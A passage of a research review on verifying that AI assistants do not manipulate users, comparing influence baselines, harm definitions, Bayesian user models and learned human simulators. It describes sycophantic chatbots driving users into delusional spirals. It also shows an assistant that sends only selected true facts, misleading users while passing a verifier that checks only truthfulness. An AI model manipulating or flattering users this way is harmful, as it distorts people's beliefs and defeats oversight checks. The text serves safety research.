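Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it makes the probabilities of their future cognitive states differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. A specification could instead compare those states with the person's initial state, or with what the person would endorse on reflection.

In the earlier example of the saver, the choice of reference path can decide whether the assistant violates a specification that allows a shift of at most 0.1 from that path. Suppose the saver follows Bayes' rule and reaches a belief of 0.889 in fund A after three messages from the assistant. Without the assistant, the saver would have read two newspaper comparisons, each as strong as one message, and reached 0.8. The shift from that path is 0.089, which is allowed. The reflective path instead uses what the saver would believe after learning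 which messages were true. If the assistant invented all three, that belief is 0.5, and the shift of 0.389 is a violation.

| Reference path | If the messages are accurate | If the messages are invented |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Shift of 0.389, violation | Shift of 0.389, violation |
| World without the assistant | Shift of 0.089, allowed | Shift of 0.089, allowed |
| Belief after learning which messages are true | No shift, allowed | Shift of 0.389, violation |

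Only the reflective path distinguishes honest advice from fabrication here, and it can do so because the messages are either true or false. Changes in preferences are harder to judge, because there may be no fact that would correct a preference.

Education is a good test because people usually welcome the change. Suppose an AI tutor turns a bored pupil into one who loves mathematics. This is a large shift from the pupil's initial state, so it counts as a violation if we measure from there. It also counts as one if we compare it with what would have happened had the AI done nothing, assuming the pupil would have stayed bored. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose letting the baseline depend on the setting, so that a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor. The AI tutor then passes if it changes the pupil about as much as a good teacher would. But being much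 more inspiring than a human tutor would also count against the AI under this baseline, and somebody has to decide which human tutor to use.

Therapy is also a hard case for the same two paths. A chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may encourage the unhealthy thought patterns that brought the patient to it. Researchers have tried to estimate the do-nothing path for recommender systems, and ARIA's example specification also uses it. Measured against that path, a recovery that would not otherwise have happened counts as a deviation. Kanwal and Tran accept that the do-nothing path is not enough as a baseline when it already includes harm, as in addiction.

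Their bounded-influence rule works with any baseline. It limits the distance between the person's average preferences under the system and under the baseline, both at each moment and in total over time. Because the rule compares only averages, it can miss influence. Suppose someone would otherwise have stayed at 0.5 on a political scale from 0 to 1, and the system is equally likely to move them to 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the rule detects no influence. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would detect it, because it compares all the probabilities.

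Kanwal and Tran also propose a rule of reflective endorsement, under which the person's final self must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. The pupil who has come to love mathematics passes, and so does a patient who is glad of the therapy. But influenced Bob passes too, because the manipulation shaped the self who judges it. Using an idealised judge, such as Bob with more knowledge and a calmer mind, would avoid this problem, but nobody can observe or question that version of him. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out many false conspiracy theories, but it would allow a lie that happens to push the saver towards the better fund.

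Ammann argues in the essays of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* and the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In one of her examples, Daniel suspects that there is something in jazz he has not yet grasped, so he goes to concerts and listens for weeks until he loves it. In another, Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion and drugs. Both start without a taste for jazz and end up loving it, so a rule that compares only their tastes before and after cannot distinguish the two cases. Ammann provisionally judges whether a change is legitimate by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

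This fits education and therapy better than a limit on distance does, because pupils and patients can often question what is happening and leave. It is less clear how this applies to someone who comes to love jazz through a recommender's videos, which Ammann regards as a mixed case. It also seems too strict for an addict who asks a clinic not to let them leave for a month because they want their own wants to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express such a wish directly, because the scores apply to steps and not to changes from one cognitive state to another.

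### Harm to a particular person

A rule that forbids only changes that harm someone could avoid judging changes in preferences, but it would still need a reference point. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) works out in detail the kind of definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, which judges harm against a default. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, and considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Most people would say that Robin has merely missed a benefit, whereas a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, has been harmed. Beckers and colleagues explain the difference by the default, which includes a tip but no golf clubs. They consider it a strength of their definition that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement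 to the default.

Their definition also covers a case in which comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the assistant gives the wrong answer. Suppose an assistant tricks a saver into buying a worthless fund at noon, and a fraudulent caller would have sold the saver the same fund at one o'clock. The saver loses the money either way, so the comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the caller never made the sale, and ask what would have happened without the assistant. The saver would have kept the money, so the assistant caused the loss. Without holding such facts fixed, if ten chatbots were each ready to sell the same bad fund, the comparison would show no harm from whichever one sold it.

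Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome of an action with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Harm to a person is how much better the default would have been for them, or zero if it would not have been better. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

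The same could be true of two debt-advice chatbots whose users do equally well on average. One might help some users and leave the others as they were, while the other ruins a few people who would have managed alone. We can't tell them apart from outcome statistics, because nobody sees the same person both with and without the advice. In the medical example, the survival rates alone are consistent with anything from 0 to 20% of patients being harmed. Richens and colleagues prove that, wherever a person's welfare depends enough on outcomes, any training objective computed only from actions and observed outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in conditions, even if the system retrains.

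Each definition has a weakness the other avoids. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows clinical guidelines does no harm when the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, if following the guidelines is the default action. Beckers and colleagues think this is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition is too hard to compute except in simple models with few possible values. That is a problem for applying it to manipulation, because a useful model of a person's beliefs is unlikely to be so simple.

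### What a human model would have to predict

Each rule requires something different from the human model, in addition to the effect of the system's messages on the person.

| Rule | What the human model must output |
|---|---|
| Limit on movement from the initial state | The person's starting state, and the probabilities of their later states with the system |
| Limit on movement from a do-nothing path | The same probabilities with and without the system, including whom else the person would have listened to |
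| Limit on movement from a human tutor's path | The same probabilities with the system and with the tutor |
| Reflective endorsement | The final self, and how that self would judge the whole history |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach, and how each would score every policy |
| No growth in factual error | The person's beliefs over time, which the verifier then compares with good evidence |
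| No counterfactual harm | How well off the same person would be under the system's action and under the default |
| Legitimate process | Whether the person could understand, stop or redirect the change at each point |

When a verifier compares the assistant's effect with a do-nothing path, both predictions should concern the same person. Suppose the developer knows only that the saver's responsiveness, c, lies between 1 and 1.5. Three messages from the assistant bring the belief to between 0.889 and 0.958, and two newspaper comparisons bring it to between 0.8 and 0.889. If the verifier treats these ranges as independent, it must allow for a shift of 0.158, which breaks the limit of 0.1. But a saver with c = 1.5 would react strongly to the newspapers as well. If the verifier uses the same c for both predictions, the shift is never more than 0.089 and the assistant passes.

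ParetoUD can work with a rougher model. If the developer lists some selves that the person could never become, the test for unambiguous desirability only gets stricter, so it remains sound as long as the list also includes every self the person could become. However, each added self may rule out another useful action.

Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the scores from many people who are already in different cognitive states, assuming that people in the same state score alike and change in the same way. To find out how Bob would judge the system after it had influenced him, a developer would have to ask people who are already conspiracy theorists and assume that Bob would become like them.

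## Can a Bayesian model of belief change support a guarantee?

Every rule in the previous section needs a model of the human. For beliefs, the obvious first choice is Bayes' rule, which the savings example used for the saver with c = 1. Bayes' rule can support a guarantee, but only for a user who interprets the assistant's messages in one particular way. Experiments from 2026 suggest that few people update as the rule prescribes.

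### What the model offers

A developer who uses Bayes' rule to model a user has to state the user's starting belief and the likelihood ratio of each message, so critics can dispute both. If the messages are independent, a verifier can bound each likelihood ratio and multiply the bounds. For example, if no message has a likelihood ratio above 1.2, ten messages can multiply the user's odds by at most 6.2. Researchers can also test the model on people, because it makes an exact prediction for every message.

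For manipulation, the main attraction of a Bayesian model is that it separates evidence from other influence. An assistant that flatters every customer would flatter this one whether or not fund A is better, so the flattery has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a Bayesian ignores it. If a real customer's belief moves after the flattery, something other than evidence moved it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the same test to chatbots, where a chatbot is sycophantic if it moves towards the user's opinion by more than the evidence justifies. The test is exact only if we know the starting confidence and how informative the source is.

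People do respond to evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises work by Costello and colleagues, who found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but that the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade without presenting counterevidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) analysed similar conversations with 659 people and found that facts and evidence were more strongly linked to belief change than any other persuasive strategy.

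A developer might therefore try to prove that the user's belief ends no further from the truth than the evidence warrants. Let u be the user's final belief in a claim. Let w be the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the same starting point on all the relevant evidence the assistant has. If the claim is true, the guarantee requires u to be at least w, and if the claim is false, it requires u to be at most w. The verifier usually doesn't know which is the case, so it has to require both, and then u must equal w. A usable version allows a tolerance, δ (delta):

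|u − w| ≤ δ

Unlike the 0.9 limit in the savings example, this rule lets honest advice move someone as far as the evidence goes.

### Five true facts out of ten

Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether fund A is better. Five favour A, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. They cancel out, so a user who starts at 0.5 should stay there, and w is 0.5.

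The assistant sends only the five favourable facts. A user who takes them for a random sample doubles the odds five times, which gives odds of 32 and a belief of 0.97. The guarantee fails by 0.47, although every message is true and the user's arithmetic is correct.

The user is wrong about how the assistant chooses its messages. When the assistant picks facts because they favour A, the likelihood ratio of a message depends on that choice. If the assistant could find five favourable facts whether or not A were true, receiving five would be no evidence for A. A verifier that checks only whether each message is true would pass this assistant.

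### An agreeable chatbot and an ideal reasoner

The assistant in this example pushes one claim, but a chatbot can also mislead a Bayesian just by agreeing with the user, without favouring any claim. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, because of reports that people had become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One of them, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

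In the model, the user is unsure about a fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the truth is that they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of data, such as news headlines. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false claim with probability 2/5.
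3. The chatbot reports one piece of data. With probability π (pi) it is sycophantic and gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

The chatbot never aims to convince the user of anything, but each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% passes 99% confidence in the claim once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by 12. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a growing belief in the false claim, and call it catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds.

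The paper reports 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), but the rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. When π = 1, the chatbot's reports contain no information about the world, and the user ends up convinced of whichever opinion they voiced first. As a rough guide to real systems, the paper cites Fanous and colleagues (2025), who measured sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models of the time.

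False information alone does not explain the result. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up random reports regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero.

#### Why a ban on false claims is not enough

In another version, the chatbot can report only true data, so it can be sycophantic only by picking the more agreeable of the two headlines. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 upward.

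The model's settings show why. When a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a headline supporting it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two headlines supports it, which has probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If the chatbot is sycophantic a fraction π of the time, the share of reported headlines that support the false opinion is 0.40 + 0.24π, which passes one half when π is about 0.42. Beyond that point, a user who keeps voicing the false opinion becomes more convinced of it on average, even though every headline is true.

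#### Why a warning is not enough

Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user starts with every value of π equally likely and infers both π and the truth about vaccines from the conversation. The rate of catastrophic spirals fell at every value of π but stayed significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agrees so often that the user notices and discounts its reports. At moderate values, the user correctly infers that the chatbot is sometimes informative, keeps learning from it, and is sometimes misled. The paper compares this to Bayesian persuasion in economics, where a strategic sender can influence even a receiver who knows the sender's strategy.

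Combining a warning with a ban on false claims did not remove the effect either. The rate was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.2 and above, and the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented things. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones. Some of the remaining increases are small, but the researchers point out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

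#### How far the result carries over to people

The simulations show that sycophancy can mislead a perfect reasoner, but they don't measure how often it misleads real people. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers for the simulations and report that the pattern does not depend strongly on them. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which strong enough outside evidence can reverse a spiral.

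An ideal Bayesian makes the best use of evidence, but other people may be harder to persuade. So Chandra and colleagues are wrong to regard the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The Bayesian needs a surplus of 12 reports to reach 99%, while a person who reacts half as strongly to each report needs 23, and a person who ignores the chatbot is immune.

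Sycophancy was common in some real delusional spirals. In the conversations analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed counterevidence. But a collection of spirals can't show how many people talk to equally flattering chatbots without being harmed.

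### More confident, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way, and they tested it on people. In their analysis, a user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot gives examples drawn from the world, and over time the user converges on the truth if it is among the hypotheses they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

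Batista and Griffiths prove that such a conversation leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged when averaged over users, yet makes each individual more confident in the hypothesis they began with. Suppose many savers are undecided between two funds and each mentions one at random. The chatbot replies with an example that favors the fund they mentioned, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Half of the savers then put the probability that the first fund is better at 0.667, and the other half put it at 0.333. The average is still 0.5, so this is another case that Kanwal and Tran's limit on averages would miss.

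The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them. A natural guess is "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied new sequences, and its instructions differed between groups.

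| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The confirming sequences all obeyed the true rule, so correct examples were enough to keep people from discovering it. Most people who saw random sequences also missed the rule, but their confidence dropped sharply.

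Some of the comparisons are weak. The difference in how often the confirming and contradicting groups found the rule could be due to chance (p = 0.143). In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, so the two averages may describe somewhat different kinds of people. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had strong feelings about the answer, unlike in most conversations about politics or health.

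### How people update on AI advice

The Chandra simulations and the Batista and Griffiths proof both assume a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Three papers from 2026 compare that assumption with the beliefs people report when they work with an AI.

#### Beliefs about how good the AI is

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

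The Bayesian benchmark treats a person's starting belief, p, as if it came from S earlier observations. After the AI has given some right and some wrong answers, the belief should be

(S × p + right answers) / (S + right answers + wrong answers)

For example, with p = 0.6 and S = 10, one right answer should raise the belief to 7/11, or about 0.64. The researchers estimated S for each person by asking how a single right or wrong answer would change their mind. On average, people's beliefs moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. Estimates of this fraction ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent answers.

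Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh on each task, which is debatable, because an AI's skill at grammar may be some evidence of its skill at travel planning. Whether or not the carryover is rational, a verifier will be wrong if it assumes that every user starts with the same view of the assistant. These views also affect behaviour, since people were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was more accurate.

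The average of one half describes few individual responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 rounds and found that people left their reported belief unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved about 95% of the Bayesian step on average. That figure covers only the rounds in which people moved, so it is not evidence that people's underlying reasoning is Bayesian. Some of the unchanged reports may also hide small shifts that people did not bother to enter on a 100-point scale.

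The second analysis compared 18 models on 656 sequences of ten reports. The "no change at all" model fitted best in 34.0% of the sequences. A model in which people respond differently before and after some point in the task fitted best in 15.4%, and one with different reactions to the AI's successes and failures in 13.4%. Plain Bayesian updating fitted best in only 5 of the 656 sequences. The comparison penalises adjustable parameters, but plain Bayes has none, so the penalty cannot explain its poor result. Ten reports are too few to identify the right model reliably. When the researchers simulated data from seven of the models, their method recovered the correct one between 4% and 60% of the time. The best model is therefore uncertain, but it is unlikely to be plain Bayes.

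#### Beliefs about the world

Those results concern people's opinion of the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how an AI's advice changes beliefs about something else. (DGP stands for data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the information.) Each of 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice, and in 78.6% of them the estimate did not change.

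We can't use Bayes' rule to predict how participants will update their beliefs unless we know how often the AI gives each recommendation for people over and under 21. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was right about 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for those under. This barely affected how they updated. Strictly, even these figures are not enough, because the participant has also seen the photograph. If the AI tends to misjudge the same faces as people do, its agreement with the participant is weaker evidence.

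Kovach and colleagues compared several models:

- The quasi-Bayesian model is Bayes' rule with adjustable weights on the recommendation and the starting belief, and an adjustable bias towards one answer. The savings formula, with its exponent c, is a simple case.
- In the contraction rule, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a belief that is typical of the recommendation.
- In weighted inertial updating, people whose belief already agrees with the recommendation don't move. Others move part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with it, which here is 0.5. The best-fitting fraction was 56%.
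- A more flexible inertial model also estimates how strong a belief each recommendation calls for, instead of fixing it at 0.5.

The researchers fitted each model to 70% of the data and used it to predict the rest, over 100 random splits. The quasi-Bayesian model had the largest error on average. It captured 42.0% of the predictable variation, compared with 90.9% for the contraction rule, 91.4% for the simple inertial model and 95.3% for the flexible one. The simple inertial model has one adjustable number and the quasi-Bayesian model has three, so flexibility does not explain the difference between them.

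The averages show where Bayes' rule goes wrong. In the table below, the Bayesian column uses the AI's actual rates and assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. The two middle rows use the midpoint of a range of starting beliefs.

| Starting belief in "over 21" | Recommendation | Bayes' rule | Simple inertial model | Average reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
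| 0.45 | Over 21 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | Under 21 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

People who were unsure moved much less than Bayes' rule predicts, and people who were nearly certain and heard the opposite moved much more. To fit the first two rows, c in the savings formula must be about 2.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, although the message is the same. A proof that assumes c = 1 would overestimate the effect on undecided users and underestimate it on those who are nearly certain. Part of the overreaction may come from the slider, since someone who enters 2% may only mean "probably not". Individuals also differed, and the quasi-Bayesian model described about a third of them better than the flexible inertial model did.

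A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that participants were Bayesian given their own beliefs about how the AI works. Kovach and colleagues show that this defense leaves the model with almost no predictions. If we may assume any beliefs about the AI, Bayes' rule can explain a move from any belief strictly between 0 and 1 to any other. The one firm prediction left is that someone who is completely certain never moves, and this conflicts with how far people moved from extreme beliefs.

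None of the three papers studied an AI that was trying to persuade anyone. In conversations, people's beliefs can also move in a direction the Bayesian model doesn't predict. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), some participants moved away from the AI's position, more often when it expressed low confidence, and some had misread its position.

### What a proof about a Bayesian user establishes

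Suppose a developer proves |u − w| ≤ δ for a Bayesian user. Then someone who starts from the stated belief, gives each message its stated weight and holds the stated view of the assistant will end up close to where the full evidence leads. This guarantee is useful because it would catch the assistant that sends five true facts out of ten. But it would pass an assistant that relies on flattery or shame, since these have a likelihood ratio of 1 in the model. Such techniques make up much of what El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulation.

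The user's view of the assistant matters as much as the other two assumptions. The four users below all receive the same five favourable facts, know that ten facts exist, and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

| What the user believes about the assistant | Final belief that A is better |
|---|---|
| It sends a random sample of the facts | 0.97 |
| It sends five favourable facts whenever at least five of the ten are favourable | 0.81 |
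| It sends every favourable fact | 0.50 |
| It would send five favourable messages whatever the facts were | 0.50 |

The second user learns from the message only that at least five of the ten facts are favourable. If each fact is favourable with probability 2/3 when A is better and 1/3 when it is not, the probability of at least five favourable facts is 0.92 when A is better and 0.21 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 4.3, and the user's belief that A is better is 0.81. The third user can infer that the other five facts are unfavourable, and the fourth learns nothing.

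A proof therefore has to state the user's beliefs about how the assistant selects facts, how many it had to choose from and whether it might invent some. Developers can't look these beliefs up. Chandra and colleagues had to assume them, and the carry-over between tasks suggests that they depend partly on the user's last interaction with the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that uses its first four questions to vary how helpful participants think the assistant is, then measures how far it can persuade them.

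If users tend to treat the facts they receive as a random sample, the developer could instead have the assistant send one. With five facts drawn at random from the ten, though, a user who trusts the sample ends at 0.33 or 0.67 about 79% of the time, and further from 0.5 otherwise. The tolerance δ would have to be at least 0.17, and the assistant would still break the rule in about one conversation in five. Sending all ten facts would leave the user at exactly 0.5. With either method, the guarantee depends much less on the human model and more on how the assistant selects evidence, which the developer can inspect. But somebody still has to list the relevant facts and judge how strong each one is, which may be feasible for two investment funds but not for a conversation that can turn to any subject.

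## Are models learned from human data accurate enough to rely on?

A developer who gives up on Bayes' rule as a model of people can try to learn a model from data instead. Today this usually means having a language model play the user, sometimes after extra training on records of how people behaved. No simulated person is yet accurate enough to support a guarantee about manipulation. The best ones predict survey answers fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how much a message will influence someone, which the guarantee depends on.

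### What "accurate enough" means in a proof

The verifier needs an error bound, e. In every conversation that the deployed assistant could have, the saver's real belief must lie within e of the belief that the model predicts, or at least do so with a stated probability. For the saver, the check then becomes

predicted belief + e ≤ 0.9

After two messages, the Bayesian model predicts 0.8, so e can be at most 0.1. After three messages, it predicts 0.889, so e can be at most 0.011.

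A good average score does not limit how wrong a model can be about individual people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and recorded their beliefs after each of its messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, one group of 44 people ended an average of 0.04 closer to the AI's position, and another group of 40 ended 0.44 closer. A model that predicted the overall average of about 0.23 for everyone would be right on average, but wrong by about 0.2 for a typical member of either group.

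A simulation can also score well on predicting people's beliefs and still be wrong about how much a message changes them. Suppose people's average belief in fund A is 0.5 without a message and 0.8 with it, and a simulation predicts 0.6 and 0.7. Each prediction is off by only 0.1, but the predicted effect of the message is 0.1 when the true effect is 0.3.

The bound must also hold for the conversations the assistant will create. Researchers mostly test simulated people on surveys, puzzles and short chats, but the delusional spirals described in the previous section developed over weeks.

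### Centaur and the difference between predicting and simulating

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to learn a general model of human behaviour. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The *Nature* version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that the training data covers 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Even a critique, also titled *Centaur*, reports that the model predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

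These scores come from predicting a person's next choice after seeing all their real choices so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) shows why this can mislead. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right on most rounds, because people mostly repeat themselves. When it plays the game itself, however, it tends to stay with its first option after the swap.

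Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, which was in its training data, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do. The first comparison is the weakest because, unlike the other two, it used choices generated by a standard learning model instead of human data.

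A verifier has to use the model in this harder way because there are no real replies to feed in before launch. The model must produce the saver's side of the whole conversation, and each mistake affects what comes next. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, and the main failure was that the simulated customers never left. A verifier cannot use such customers to find out which messages would drive real people away.

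Centaur may also respond too little to changes in its input. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions that accompany the experiments and concluded that the model is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. According to Neuroscience News, its high scores probably come from learned answer patterns. This matters for manipulation because a verifier would use the model to predict how people respond when the wording of a message changes.

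The evidence for Centaur is better as a source of hypotheses. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of decision-making from 50 experiments on Centaur's simulated participants. The researchers tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used and found that such theories can generalise to people. But a developer may discover that a certificate is wrong only after the product has harmed someone, whereas a scientist can discover that a hypothesis is wrong in the next human experiment.

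### Simulating particular people

Guarantees about individuals need more than a model of the average participant. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys and experiments. In the current version of the work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's interview and survey answers and imitates that person. It matched 72.8% of their answers to General Social Survey questions it had not seen. Choosing the most common answer for everybody would match 59.3%, and people who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves.

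The simulated players did much worse in economic games played for real money. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. When people played again two weeks later, their own choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would maximise their earnings. This is a bad sign for a human model meant to detect manipulation, which often exploits departures from that kind of rationality.

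Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their digital twins, each a simulation of one real person, came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the researchers asked people and their twins the same questions. In the table, an accuracy of 1 is perfect, and an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

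| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, for comparison) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers barely improved the accuracy. They improved the correlation more, but a developer can still learn little from a correlation of 0.2 about which savers are unusually easy to influence.

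Park and colleagues tested for the same weakness and got better results. Their simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulated person 64% of the time. The newer language model and the interviews may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed, as Peng and colleagues deliberately used a wide range of topics, including luxury goods, privacy and creativity.

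### Predicting what a message will do

The results most relevant to manipulation are about how messages affect people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, matching or beating human forecasters. It also predicted the results of studies that were not public when its training data ended, so memory alone does not explain its success. However, it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

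A model whose predictions correlate highly with real effects can help an advertiser choose the better of two messages, but a verifier needs to know how large the effect is. When Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with simulated people, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large.

These models' errors go both ways, so an assistant that passes in the model may still fail in reality. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that two language models overestimated belief change on average and that GPT-4o underestimated it. Overestimates would be tolerable if they were consistent, because they would only lead to some needless rejections.

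Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a model that predicts people's answers well also predicts treatment effects well. They used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate views and behaviour. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 points of simple regression models. But their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from real outcomes in the experiment.

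Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no message, as a careful developer might. This made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the worst case, the error for people's actual behaviour rose from 8 points to 44. The three language models were small and some were old, so newer ones might do better. But a developer who could check only against answers from people who had received no message would not have noticed the problem.

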